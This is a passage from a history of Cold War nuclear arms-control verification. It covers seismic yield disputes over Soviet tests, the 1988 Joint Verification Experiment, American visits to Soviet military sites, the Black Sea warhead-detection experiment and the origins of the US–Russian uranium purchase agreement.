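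Evernden and Marsh preferred a larger correction, 0.45, but they started from a different Nevada line, on which a magnitude of 6.2 meant 600 to 700 kilotons. Their estimates for the five biggest Soviet tests therefore still averaged about 175 kilotons. Sykes explains that the figure of 0.35 compares tests in the same kind of rock. Most American tests took place in softer rock, which raises the overall difference to between 0.4 and 0.5. Evernden and Marsh did not think their 175-kiloton average proved cheating, because small errors in the line or differences in the local rock could account for the excess.

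With a bias of 0.35, the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976–1986 averaged almost exactly 150 kilotons. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above the limit. So did about ten American tests when seismologists analyzed them the same way. If a country tests right at a limit, measurement error alone will make about half of those tests appear to exceed it. The Soviets may have caused the jump in magnitude after 1976 simply by moving their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

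### What a "factor of two" means

Even with the right bias, individual readings scatter. American officials said their seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that about 95 of 100 readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, a Pentagon witness, told the Senate in 1987 that a test read as 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Pentagon witnesses also argued that cheating on this scale would matter because most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons.

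Van der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. It would be just as likely to be measured above 600, and the testing country could not control the direction of the error. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both be measured at 150 or less is below one in 1,600.

That answer works for random errors, but a bias shifts every reading from a test site by the same amount, so more tests do not average it out. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that a country could exploit a bias its rival had not noticed. This one made Soviet tests look larger than they were, so it would not have helped the Soviet Union cheat. Still, the administration was right that the bias should be measured, and the best way was to calibrate the site by recording explosions there whose yields were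 known independently.

Seismologists could reduce the scatter by combining P-waves with surface waves and with Lg waves, which stay trapped in the Earth's crust. Three independent methods, each good to a factor of two, together give a factor of about 1.5. The office's figures for large explosions, and what they mean for a test of 150 kilotons, were as follows:

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range of readings, in kilotons |
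|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as officials usually described it | 2 | 75–300 |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | about 94–240 at the wider factor |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, as the administration described it | 1.3 | 115–195 |

### What the stations in Kazakhstan measured

The joint stations could not record the disputed explosions, because the largest had taken place before 1986 and the Soviets had the nearby instruments switched off during later ones. But scientists could use the stations to measure how quiet the ground was and how well it carried seismic waves. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes boreholes 20 centimetres wide, with equipment that sampled the ground's motion 250 times a second.

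In *Studies of high-frequency seismic noise in eastern Kazakhstan* (1988), Berger and another group of colleagues found that placing instruments in boreholes at two of the three sites cut the noise above about 20 vibrations a second by 10 decibels, or roughly a factor of three in amplitude. The improvement was greater in high wind. The third site, Karasu, stood on exposed ground, and its surface instruments were 15 to 20 decibels noisier than the one in the borehole. None of the sites was as quiet as the best in Texas.

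In 1987 Soviet crews set off three buried chemical charges, of 10, 20 and 10 tons, and seismometers 156 to 637 kilometres away recorded them. *High-frequency seismic observation in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* reports that the signal was at best 400 times the noise for P-waves travelling through the crust, and 200 times for Lg waves. About 250 kilometres away, the signal was still twice the noise at 50 vibrations a second. A similar experiment in Nevada gave much weaker signals against similar background noise. This fitted the general view that Kazakh rock carries seismic waves better. But these waves had stayed in the crust, so they could not be used to measure the bias for P-waves that pass through the hot rock deeper down.

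The recordings showed that nearby stations could detect explosions as small as ten tons, or a hundredth of a kiloton. They were also relevant to the old worry that a bomb could be muffled in a cavern. The 10-ton charges had magnitudes of 2.8 to 3.3, depending on the scale. By Sykes's figures, a fully muffled one-kiloton bomb in salt would have a magnitude of about 2.6, and a ten-kiloton one about 3.4. Stations like these could therefore probably detect a muffled test of a few kilotons at the same distances.

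But they would have had trouble telling that it was a nuclear test. A quarry blast and a small nuclear explosion produce very similar waves, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no routine way to distinguish a large chemical blast from a muffled bomb with confidence. It thought tests above 10 kilotons were easy to monitor from outside the Soviet Union. Between one or two kilotons and 10, a treaty would need stations across the country and rules for large chemical explosions. Below one or two kilotons, nobody could yet promise to identify a muffled test. Three stations on granite around one test site could not show how well a national network would work.

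Some of the project's supporters were more optimistic. Archambeau and Evernden had argued in 1986 that vibrations at around 30 cycles a second would separate explosions from earthquakes even at low yields. Brune, Keith Priestley and William Walter, who had all worked on the Kazakh stations, tested the idea with a fourth seismologist in a paper in Priestley's *Propagation of Regional Phases in the Basin and Range* (1990). They found that larger earthquakes produced stronger high-frequency waves than Archambeau's model predicted, and that the readings from explosions were widely scattered. These results weakened the case for a test ban, and it speaks well for the team that three of its members published them.

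### A cable beside the bomb

The administration's preferred method, CORRTEX, avoids the deep rock. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. Electronics on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so an analyst who knows the surrounding rock can work out the yield.

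Officials called this a direct measurement. Van der Vink and Paine reply that it also infers yield from the movement of rock. They note that for a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The analyst also has to choose which part of the recording to use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one choice gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. The administration's factor of 1.3 came from four trials in Nevada and applied only to kinds of rock in which Americans had already tested.

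A more basic limitation is that CORRTEX cannot detect a secret explosion, because the host has to announce the test and let foreigners drill beside the bomb. In *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* (1988), the physicist Frederick Lamb concluded that such techniques could monitor compliance with the threshold treaty, given suitable arrangements, but were irrelevant to a complete ban.

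### Two tests, measured by both sides

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Washington summit in December 1987 to try the methods on each other's territory. Their foreign ministers signed the terms of the Joint Verification Experiment in Moscow on 30 May 1988, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts in *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. The terms called for one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, each between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each country would bring its own equipment to both tests, and they would also record the tests at five distant seismic stations in each country.

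In July the US Air Force loaded about 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk, according to captions in the James Martin Center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Each side was letting the other lower a cable to within about ten metres of a live bomb. The National Archives lists papers that the Americans gave the Soviets, including an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", which was presumably meant to keep the cables from picking up anything about the weapon's design.

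The Nevada test on 17 August embarrassed the United States because leaked CORRTEX readings put it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the Americans had called unreliable, gave 140. The State Department replied that the test was within the limit. It may well have been, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of 1.3 and would often measure a 140-kiloton explosion as 155 or more. The US government had made less allowance for such error when judging Soviet tests.

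The Soviet test followed on 14 September. According to *New York Times* figures cited by Sykes, the American cable measurement gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Sykes and his colleague Göran Ekström estimated 113 kilotons from seismic magnitudes, 2 percent below the American figure and 7 percent below the Soviet one. They published after the newspaper had printed the cable readings, so their estimate was not a blind prediction, but it was consistent with the lines relating magnitude to yield that Sykes and his colleagues had drawn earlier from explosions elsewhere. The surface waves agreed less well, giving estimates of up to 145 kilotons.

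To make a separate estimate, Priestley and Walter used a grant from NRDC to join two Soviet seismologists in putting instruments back at the three old station sites. They also used a Soviet station at Talgar. This time the instruments were left on. From the Lg waves at the three closer stations, Priestley and his co-authors calculated 118 kilotons with one published Nevada formula and 148 with another. The 30-kiloton difference came entirely from the choice of formula, since the recordings were the same. The close match between 113, 115 and 122 was therefore probably partly luck, because neither method was that accurate.

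The experiment also helped analysts check the old accusations of Soviet violations. A test of known size shows how seismic magnitude relates to explosive size at its site, so they could recalculate the size of every earlier test there. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment had relayed the argument that a government hiding years of violations would be unlikely to give its rival that opportunity.

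In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many tests from before 1973. Sykes checked them by fitting a line to explosions of known yield elsewhere and correcting it for the Kazakh rock without using the new Soviet numbers. The large tests fell very close to the line. Frode Ringdal of Norway and Peter Marshall of Britain estimated yields from recordings of 96 presumed nuclear explosions at the Kazakh site (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989), and their estimates agreed with Sykes's to within about 15 percent.

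By then Sykes could say that every Kazakh test from 1976 to mid-1988 was consistent with the treaty. His average estimates for five of them were above the 150-kiloton limit, the highest at 170. He could rule out the much larger violations that Pentagon witnesses had warned about, but not an excess of about 10 percent.

### Ratification, and what the doubt was for

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, with new rules for measuring large tests by seismic and cable methods. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), data from the joint experiment were key to the treaty's entry into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates that to 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test had taken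 place on 24 October, so the Americans never used the new rules to measure a Soviet test.

Van der Vink and Paine think the long argument over accuracy was largely a way to put off a complete test ban. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine had lobbied for a ban in Congress before he joined NRDC. But they can point to several decisions that are hard to explain otherwise. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, then withdrew the offer after the Soviets accepted, citing export controls imposed over Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for 12 more stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. The following year its witnesses called the congressional study "flawed" but supplied no technical evidence when the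 committee asked for it.

The administration's case for better measurement was stronger than its conduct. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported the administration's main complaint, that seismology from a distance was not accurate enough to verify the treaty. The data exchange in the original protocol would not have solved this problem by itself, because the Soviet government would have supplied the yields with no independent check. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts questioned the value of such data for this reason. Measuring one or two Soviet tests by cable was a sensible answer.

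The administration wanted much more than that. It proposed using CORRTEX on every test above 50 kilotons, although calibrated seismic methods would have been about as accurate and would not have required foreigners at the test site each time. It also kept alleging violations although its own weapons scientists had found none. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads, had studied the pattern of Soviet tests, and one testified in February 1987 that it was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. This testimony was highly credible because the laboratory had no obvious motive to clear Moscow. Sixteen months later, the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the evidence for a likely violation had grown stronger.

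Recordings that anyone could obtain did most to settle the dispute among seismologists. Sykes, Ringdal and Marshall did not need to trust one another or the Soviet authorities, because each could repeat the others' calculations. The US government changed its position only after American technicians had measured a Soviet explosion with American equipment. The Cold War was also ending by then, and it is hard to say how much the measurement and the political thaw each contributed. Personal trust seems to have come later, as a result of the work. The James Martin Center's *30th Anniversary of JVE* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists had mattered more than the measurements.

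Outsiders never got to check the official figures from the experiment. The US government refused to release them, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his side had suggested doing so. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued. The Energy Department argued that the evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay, and that the department could not disclose what it knew of the Soviet position because diplomatic exchanges were confidential. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

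## Measuring a Soviet warhead and visiting disputed sites, 1987–1989

The Reagan administration had a better case against a Soviet radar than against Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar in the interior could also serve for "battle management", working out where each incoming warhead is heading and directing interceptors against it. Such radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, as the *Los Angeles Times* explained in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, so this one could have been the first sign of an illegal network. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the location rule did not cover.

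Cochran suggested to Velikhov, his partner in the seismic project, that some Americans visit the site, and Velikhov got approval. In early September 1987 three Democratic members of the House spent four hours there with Cochran, Archambeau and four congressional aides. They were the first Westerners to visit. They saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home concrete samples, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

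The visitors judged the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose from its concrete and its antennas. The builders had not reinforced the walls against nuclear blast, although a battle-management radar, which directs interceptors, has to keep working while warheads explode nearby. The antenna spacing also indicated a wavelength too long for battle management. A radar of this type steers its beam by shifting the timing of the signals at many small antennas, and designers usually space these about half a wavelength apart, so anyone who can see the spacing can estimate the wavelength. Von Hippel and colleagues conclude in their 2026 account that this was an early-warning radar.

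The congressmen went further and announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". What they had seen did not support that conclusion. The treaty's rule about location applied to early-warning radars, so they had just gathered good evidence that this one was in the wrong place. American diplomats argued in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* that the radar's location and orientation were themselves the violation. A State Department spokesman said the visit had not changed this view, and he suspected it was a publicity exercise.

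Specialists in both governments already knew most of this. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes a June 1986 report in which the CIA correctly identified the radar as an early-warning system. The CIA thought Soviet planners had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport, and kept the report secret until 2000. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, conceded in a memo later published by the National Security Archive that the radar was inconsistent with the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The administration's public warnings about battle management therefore contradicted its own intelligence, and the Soviet explanation about satellites was untrue.

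Velikhov's openness embarrassed him a little. When one of the aides called the construction "shoddy" in the *New York Times*, he complained to Cochran that it was like inviting people home and having them tell the newspapers about his dirty bathroom. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say the trip deflated American concerns about the radar. That may be true of Congress, but the administration did not change its demand. In October 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a one-year halt in construction, and Shultz replied that only dismantling would do. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviet government began tearing the radar down. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, but in November 1987 he had signed a memo about which concessions to seek in return for action on the radar.

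### A plutonium city and a "killer" laser

In July 1989 Velikhov took another group of congressmen, reporters and scientists to two more secret sites. They flew first to Ozersk, a closed city in the Urals that did not appear on public maps and that no foreigner had visited. It was near the reactors that had made the first Soviet plutonium. Von Hippel, who was in the group, was promoting a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Velikhov wanted him to see that the Soviet Union had begun shutting down its reactors.

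The visitors stood on top of the oldest reactor, which had closed two years earlier. But one idle reactor is weak evidence about a whole country's production. Eight more large reactors were at two sites in Siberia, and the hosts did not show the visitors the plant at Ozersk that separated plutonium from spent fuel. The group's fact sheets, which Cochran, Paine and von Hippel published in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, relied partly on briefings by the Soviet staff.

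The staff admitted that the plant had dumped radioactive caesium into a small lake, and said that an hour at one spot on its shore would be fatal. Later events also supported what Velikhov had wanted to show. The Soviet Union closed another of the four large reactors at Ozersk the month after the visit and the last two in 1990. But members of the group found almost no one in the Bush administration who was seriously interested in a plutonium freeze, according to Physics Today (1989). Five years later the two governments agreed on a way to check that each other's closed reactors stayed closed, an agreement that von Hippel and colleagues trace to the visit.

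The group went on to Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test site in Kazakhstan. In 1985 the Pentagon had claimed in its annual booklet *Soviet Military Power* that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and had included a drawing of a beam rising from Sary Shagan into space. In February 1987 Velikhov had asked to open the site to Americans. Central Committee staff advised against it because the visitors would realise how old the equipment was, and the leadership refused.

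The visitors could now follow the beam's path from the pointing device back to the lasers. One line led to nineteen ruby lasers with a combined power of about 100 watts, and the other to a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser similar to those that factories use for cutting and welding. The US Army was testing a million-watt laser at the time. The staff said they had tracked an aircraft but had never detected a reflection from a satellite, even one fitted with a special reflector. When NRDC later showed photographs of the lasers to specialists from American military laboratories, one of them called the lasers "toys."

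A laser expert could reach that verdict from the photographs alone, without trusting Velikhov or von Hippel. But the photographs covered only the one building. The hosts also showed the group an underground bunker where the Soviets had once planned a much more powerful, explosion-driven laser, and the visitors had to take their word that the programme was over. In the same issue of Physics Today, Velikhov described the remains of the early laser work at the site as "empty structures". That December a Soviet delegation toured a California laser site belonging to Reagan's missile-defence programme, the first such visit, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility*.

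### How far away can a detector find a warhead?

A few days before these visits, the same group had watched American physicists measure a live Soviet warhead. The measurement grew out of a dispute over cruise missiles on ships. American missiles could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, so Soviet negotiators wanted to limit them. The Americans answered that nobody could verify a limit, because the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical.

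Valery Barsukov, director of the Vernadsky Institute of geochemistry in Moscow, claimed that radiation detectors could find nuclear warheads from kilometres away, and Velikhov repeated the claim. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Academy's Space Research Institute, wanted to prove Barsukov wrong. In 1987 Sagdeev and von Hippel set up a joint study between the Federation of American Scientists and the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group Velikhov had founded after Reagan announced his missile-defence plan. Von Hippel was mainly interested in verifying that countries dismantled their warheads. American officials told the Senate in 1988 that such verification would be too intrusive.

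A kilometre is too far away for a detector to find a warhead. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. Air also blocks much of it. The most useful gamma rays from uranium-235 travel an average of 65 metres through air before they hit something, so only about two in ten million would cross a kilometre undisturbed. The remaining signal must then stand out against natural radioactivity. Using four simplified warhead designs, the American and Soviet physicists estimated that a detector could find an unshielded warhead from tens of metres away.

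### Aboard the Slava

In the spring of 1988 Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test detectors on a ship. Before spending $70,000 on equipment, Cochran asked for and received Velikhov's assurance that he could use it on a real warhead. The US government opposed the experiment. The US Navy refused to confirm or deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, partly because the subject was sensitive in foreign ports, and it did not want to set a precedent for Soviet inspectors aboard its own ships.

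Velikhov's assurance depended on Gorbachev's support. Yuli Khariton, the chief weapons designer at the Soviet laboratory Arzamas-16, strongly objected to letting foreigners near a warhead, but Gorbachev overruled him. Khariton told von Hippel this a few years later. Steve Fetter, the American physicist who analysed the data, also remembers in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that the Soviet weapons scientists disapproved. Several of them had never met an American before.

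The experiment took place on 5 July 1989 on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Soviet Navy had removed all the ship's cruise missiles except one, which was nuclear-armed and sat in a launch tube near the bow. The Americans had to take the navy's word that no other nuclear weapon was aboard. Their hosts also told them where on the tube to put the detector, although the Americans checked the spot with a small hand-held instrument.

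Cochran's team of five had brought two identical germanium detectors, but one broke on the journey. The evening before the experiment, Cochran learned that he would have only ten minutes to record (Fetter remembers five). A KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit, but Cochran and Fetter slipped in some set-up and calibration periods before the official count began. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports three measurements totalling about 24 minutes, taken 73 centimetres from the centre of the missile. The extra time improved the data, but it also gave Soviet officials good reason not to rely on visitors to keep to the rules.

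The method works because each kind of radioactive nucleus emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A germanium crystal turns each gamma ray it absorbs into an electrical pulse whose size gives the ray's energy, and an analyser sorts the pulses into about 4,000 narrow channels. After a few minutes, peaks build up at the energies emitted by whatever is in front of the detector. Uranium-235 produces a strong peak at 186 thousand electronvolts (keV), while plutonium-239 produces several, including ones at 375 and 414 keV. The American detector could measure energies to within about 2 keV, so there was little risk of confusing these materials with anything else.

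The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty launch tube next to it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The natural background varied by about a factor of two over that distance, so a high count alone is a poor way to search a ship. Allowing for this variation, the team calculated that a rise in the total count would reveal a warhead only within two to five metres, and that a bigger detector would not help. Individual peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum were detectable from four or five metres above the launcher and identified the material as uranium-235 or plutonium-239.

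The results did not match the joint study's simplified designs. The physicists detected a strong signal from uranium-235 and hardly any from uranium-238, the common form of the metal. They had expected the reverse because they assumed the uranium-235 would lie behind the uranium-238. They also found traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors and does not occur in nature, so Soviet plants must have made this weapon's uranium partly from used reactor fuel.

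The scientists tried seven types of detector, including the American germanium detector. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Fetter and von Hippel thought the helicopter test was the most interesting Soviet one.

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium | On the launch tube | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet germanium | On the launch tube | Similar data, less sharp |
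| American sodium iodide, portable | Aboard | Added nothing to the germanium data |
| Soviet sodium iodide, portable | Aboard | Added nothing to the germanium data |
| Soviet sodium iodide, large array | On a ship passing alongside | Did not find the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Did not find the warhead |
| Soviet helium-3 neutron detectors | In two helicopters | Located the warhead from about 30 and 76 metres |

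The helicopters' detectors counted neutrons from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium that sometimes splits on its own. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) divided the ship into ten zones and compared the count in each with a detection threshold. From about 30 metres, the zone with the loaded launcher gave 6.9 counts a second above the background, against a threshold of 2.5. From 76 metres it gave 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. The analysts knew in advance where the warhead was. They put the system's full range at 100 to 150 metres.

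They also disclosed that Soviet Navy helicopters had flown the system past NATO ships in 1978 and 1979 and had detected nuclear weapons on some American ones. They named the aircraft carrier *America* and three other vessels as examples, with dates and positions. The US Navy was refusing at the time to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

Both detectors that failed were Soviet. The large array picked up radioactivity in the cruiser's steel but could not distinguish the warhead from it. The truck-mounted telescope's operators said it had worked from about 12 metres in port a few days earlier, but off Yalta the ship was much too far away. Cochran says the telescope belonged to Barsukov's institute, while Fetter and von Hippel say the large array did. Barsukov had talked of detecting warheads from kilometres away, but on either account his institute's detector failed to find one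 whose position the institute already knew.

Gamma-ray detectors do not work if there is enough heavy metal in the way. Each equally thick layer of shielding absorbs the same fraction of the rays that reach it, so the signal falls very fast as the shield gets thicker. Gamma rays of 186 keV travel about a millimetre through lead on average, and a centimetre would stop all but about one in 20,000. The gamma rays that were hardest to hide on the *Slava* were the much more energetic ones that result from the decay of uranium-232. A thick layer of tungsten would have hidden even these, and the launch tube had 12 centimetres of free space for one. Inspectors could discover such a layer by looking inside the tube or by shining gamma rays through it. But a detector on a ship cannot find a warhead that the owner keeps on land until a crisis.

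### What the spectrum gave away

Hoffman writes that Soviet officials had rehearsed the visit for weeks because they feared the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design. To find out whether the spectrum could reveal the design, Fetter's team tried to reconstruct the warhead from it. They modelled the warhead as nested shells of plutonium, explosive, uranium and steel, and adjusted the thicknesses until the calculated peaks matched the real ones. Far too many combinations matched to identify the design, because a change in one layer could make up for a change in another. The plutonium could weigh anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms, and the explosive could be 3 to 10 centimetres thick. The team concluded that recording for less than an hour from a few positions would not reveal sensitive details.

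The Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and scientists at Lawrence Livermore, the American warhead laboratory, reportedly showed why. Cochran says they began with a library of real American designs and looked for the features that best fitted the spectrum from the *Slava*. He was told they identified the weapon as a two-stage "oralloy burner". "Oralloy" is an old American code name for highly enriched uranium, and in a two-stage weapon a first nuclear explosion sets off a second. Chinese scientists may have done the same analysis.

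This is second-hand, but the published measurements make it plausible. Fetter and colleagues remark in a note to their *Science* paper that the readings from in front of the launcher might fit a thermonuclear weapon with its second stage facing forward. A few months after the experiment, Cochran wrote in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* that a few more readings several centimetres apart might have shown whether there were two stages and how far apart they were.

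The two laboratories' view is more convincing. Fetter's team had no secret designs for comparison, so a wide range of solutions looked equally good to them. A weapons laboratory can rule most of these out. Outside scientists, however honest, cannot promise a host that the other side's bomb designers will learn nothing from a measurement. Cochran thought Livermore's conclusion did the Soviet Union no harm, and he may have been right about this particular warhead. Khariton still had good grounds for objecting, especially because the Americans published the spectrum.

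As precautions, Fetter and colleagues suggested that the two sides could keep the data confidential or build a detector that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy around the telltale peaks. Cochran proposed a detector that would show only whether chosen peaks were present, an early version of what specialists now call an information barrier.

### Powell's reply and the withdrawals of 1991

Cochran also wanted to get nuclear weapons off ships altogether. The Americans had discussed this informally with Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, on the eve of the experiment. Back in Washington, Cochran met General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a Soviet embassy reception. He told Powell that Moscow would probably store its tactical naval warheads on shore if the United States did the same, and followed up with a letter in November.

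Powell rejected the idea on 11 December 1989. He wrote that storing the weapons on shore did not suit the way the navy operated, and that putting them back on ships when tensions were rising could send an exaggerated signal. He also said nobody had found an effective way to verify such an arrangement. The experiment had some relevance to verification, though it had also shown how easily shielding could defeat the detectors. Powell's best argument was probably the danger of reloading ships in a crisis, which the experiment did not address.

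Less than two years later, on 27 September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, including the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The announcement came a month after Soviet hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Gorbachev made a similar pledge on 5 October, and both countries carried out the withdrawals over about the next two years, without a treaty or joint verification. Cochran thinks this was a missed opportunity, because each side would have more confidence in the other's later declarations if they had started checking then.

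## American and Russian weapons laboratories working together from 1988

Soviet warhead designers had little part in the exchanges that Velikhov arranged, and Khariton had tried to stop one of those exchanges. The designers got to know their American counterparts through the two jointly measured tests of 1988. A small group of specialists from both sides worked together for more than two years, first planning the tests and then settling the treaty's remaining rules in Geneva. Several of the Americans discussed that period in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), a round table at the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

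Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, made a strong impression on the Americans. He shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were faster than the agreement allowed, fast enough to record secrets about the bomb's performance. Don Eilers of Los Alamos thought he did it to show that the Soviets had good technology, and the Americans had nothing comparable there. Mikhailov also told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that targeted American cities, and that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to them.

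In Phippen's *Doomed to Cooperate* (2020), Siegfried Hecker recalls having steak and beer with the Soviets after the Nevada explosion, when he was director of Los Alamos. He asked one of them whether it hadn't all gone well. The man seemed unimpressed and said they should do joint science experiments in future. In 1996 Hecker had placed the conversation in a mess hall and named the scientist as Vadim Simonenko, from Chelyabinsk-70, the second Soviet warhead laboratory.

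Simonenko wanted to do the science underground, apparently with nuclear explosions. An opponent of testing would have found the proposal less appealing than Hecker did. Paine told Columbia University that one could almost see the 1988 tests as two weapons establishments "colluding with one another to keep the whole thing going".

The Soviet laboratories hosted visitors from the other side well before the American ones did. In August 1990 Evgenii Avrorin, the scientific head of Chelyabinsk-70, showed four Americans round and gave them a list of 13 subjects for joint work. Two months later Mikhailov surprised an American delegation in Moscow by inviting them to Arzamas-16, where Khariton told them he had been waiting forty years for this. Mikhailov had needed two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy to arrange the visit.

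Washington moved more slowly. John Shaner, a Los Alamos physicist who had been on the August trip, wrote a plan that began with an exchange of laboratory directors. Hecker sent it to the National Security Council, which was busy with the Gulf War, and heard nothing for about nine months. He admits that the Americans suspected the Soviets of wanting contact only to gather intelligence, and that this suspicion took a long time to fade.

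### Six workshops and a uranium sale

Mikhailov could also reach Americans through six workshops that NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists held with Soviet and later Russian officials between October 1990 and December 1993. They discussed how to verify the dismantling of warheads and what to do with the plutonium and uranium inside. The Energy Department, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, tried to keep its scientists away. Cochran and Paine (1992) told the Senate that the department did so until mid-December 1991 because, it said, the subject was not on the administration's arms control agenda.

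At the Washington workshop in October 1991, Paine arranged for Mikhailov to meet a group of senators. Mikhailov wanted American money for a building to store plutonium from dismantled warheads. The following month Congress set aside $400 million of the defence budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, under what became known as the Nunn–Lugar programme after the two senators behind it. By December Mikhailov was proposing to spend all $400 million on the storage building.

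The December workshop took place in Moscow and Kiev while the Soviet Union was breaking up. CHETEK, a company that hoped to sell nuclear explosions for destroying toxic waste, surprised the Americans with a banquet. It turned out to be paying most of their local expenses, as Paine and Cochran recount in *Kiev Conference*. In Kiev, Cochran put a tag on the back of his wristwatch. He considered the tag impossible to forge, and proposed tagging the warheads that were leaving Ukraine for Russia. General Sergei Zelentsov, from the directorate in charge of the weapons, answered that "no inspections of nuclear weapons by strangers are allowed". He would not go further unless the United States accepted the same checks, which the Bush administration opposed. Cochran had worked with Soviet scientists for five years by then, but neither he nor they could consent on behalf of the US government.

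The most important conversation of the series took place during a break in the Washington workshop on 19 October 1991, when Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who knew the uranium market well, asked Mikhailov whether he would consider selling the uranium in Soviet weapons. Mikhailov said the idea was interesting and asked how much. Neff suggested 500 tonnes, which he thought was a high estimate, according to The New York Times' *From Warheads to Cheap Energy* (2014). He later said he would have asked for 700 if he had known how much the Soviets had. *Energy from Bombs* estimates that the Soviet Union had produced more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons.

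Specialists on both sides already knew that weapons uranium could be diluted into reactor fuel. Weapons uranium is typically about 90 percent uranium-235, most power reactors need fuel with about 4 percent, and natural uranium contains 0.7 percent. Diluting one tonne of weapons uranium to reactor grade therefore takes (90 − 4)/(4 − 0.7), or about 26, tonnes of natural uranium.

The harder problem was the uranium market. Neff warned in *A Grand Uranium Bargain* (1991), a newspaper article published five days after the conversation, that Soviet exports were already driving some uranium producers out of business (quoted in The Hindu). To solve this, he proposed in *Integrating uranium from weapons into the civil fuel cycle* (1993) that the diluted uranium replace fuel from American enrichment plants, which consumed huge amounts of electricity.

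Governments then took over. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, brought Velikhov to Camp David in February 1992, and they offered President Bush uranium and plutonium. Jeffrey Hughes, who interviewed Paine for Columbia University, traced the exchange in declassified records. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected that the navy already had enough of such uranium. Velikhov had already made the case to Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, who replied that companies would buy the uranium once it was diluted. The agreement ran from 1993 to 2013, and its uranium supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Columbia University's AC4 institute, in *Origin of the Agreement*, puts the agreement's value at $17 billion.

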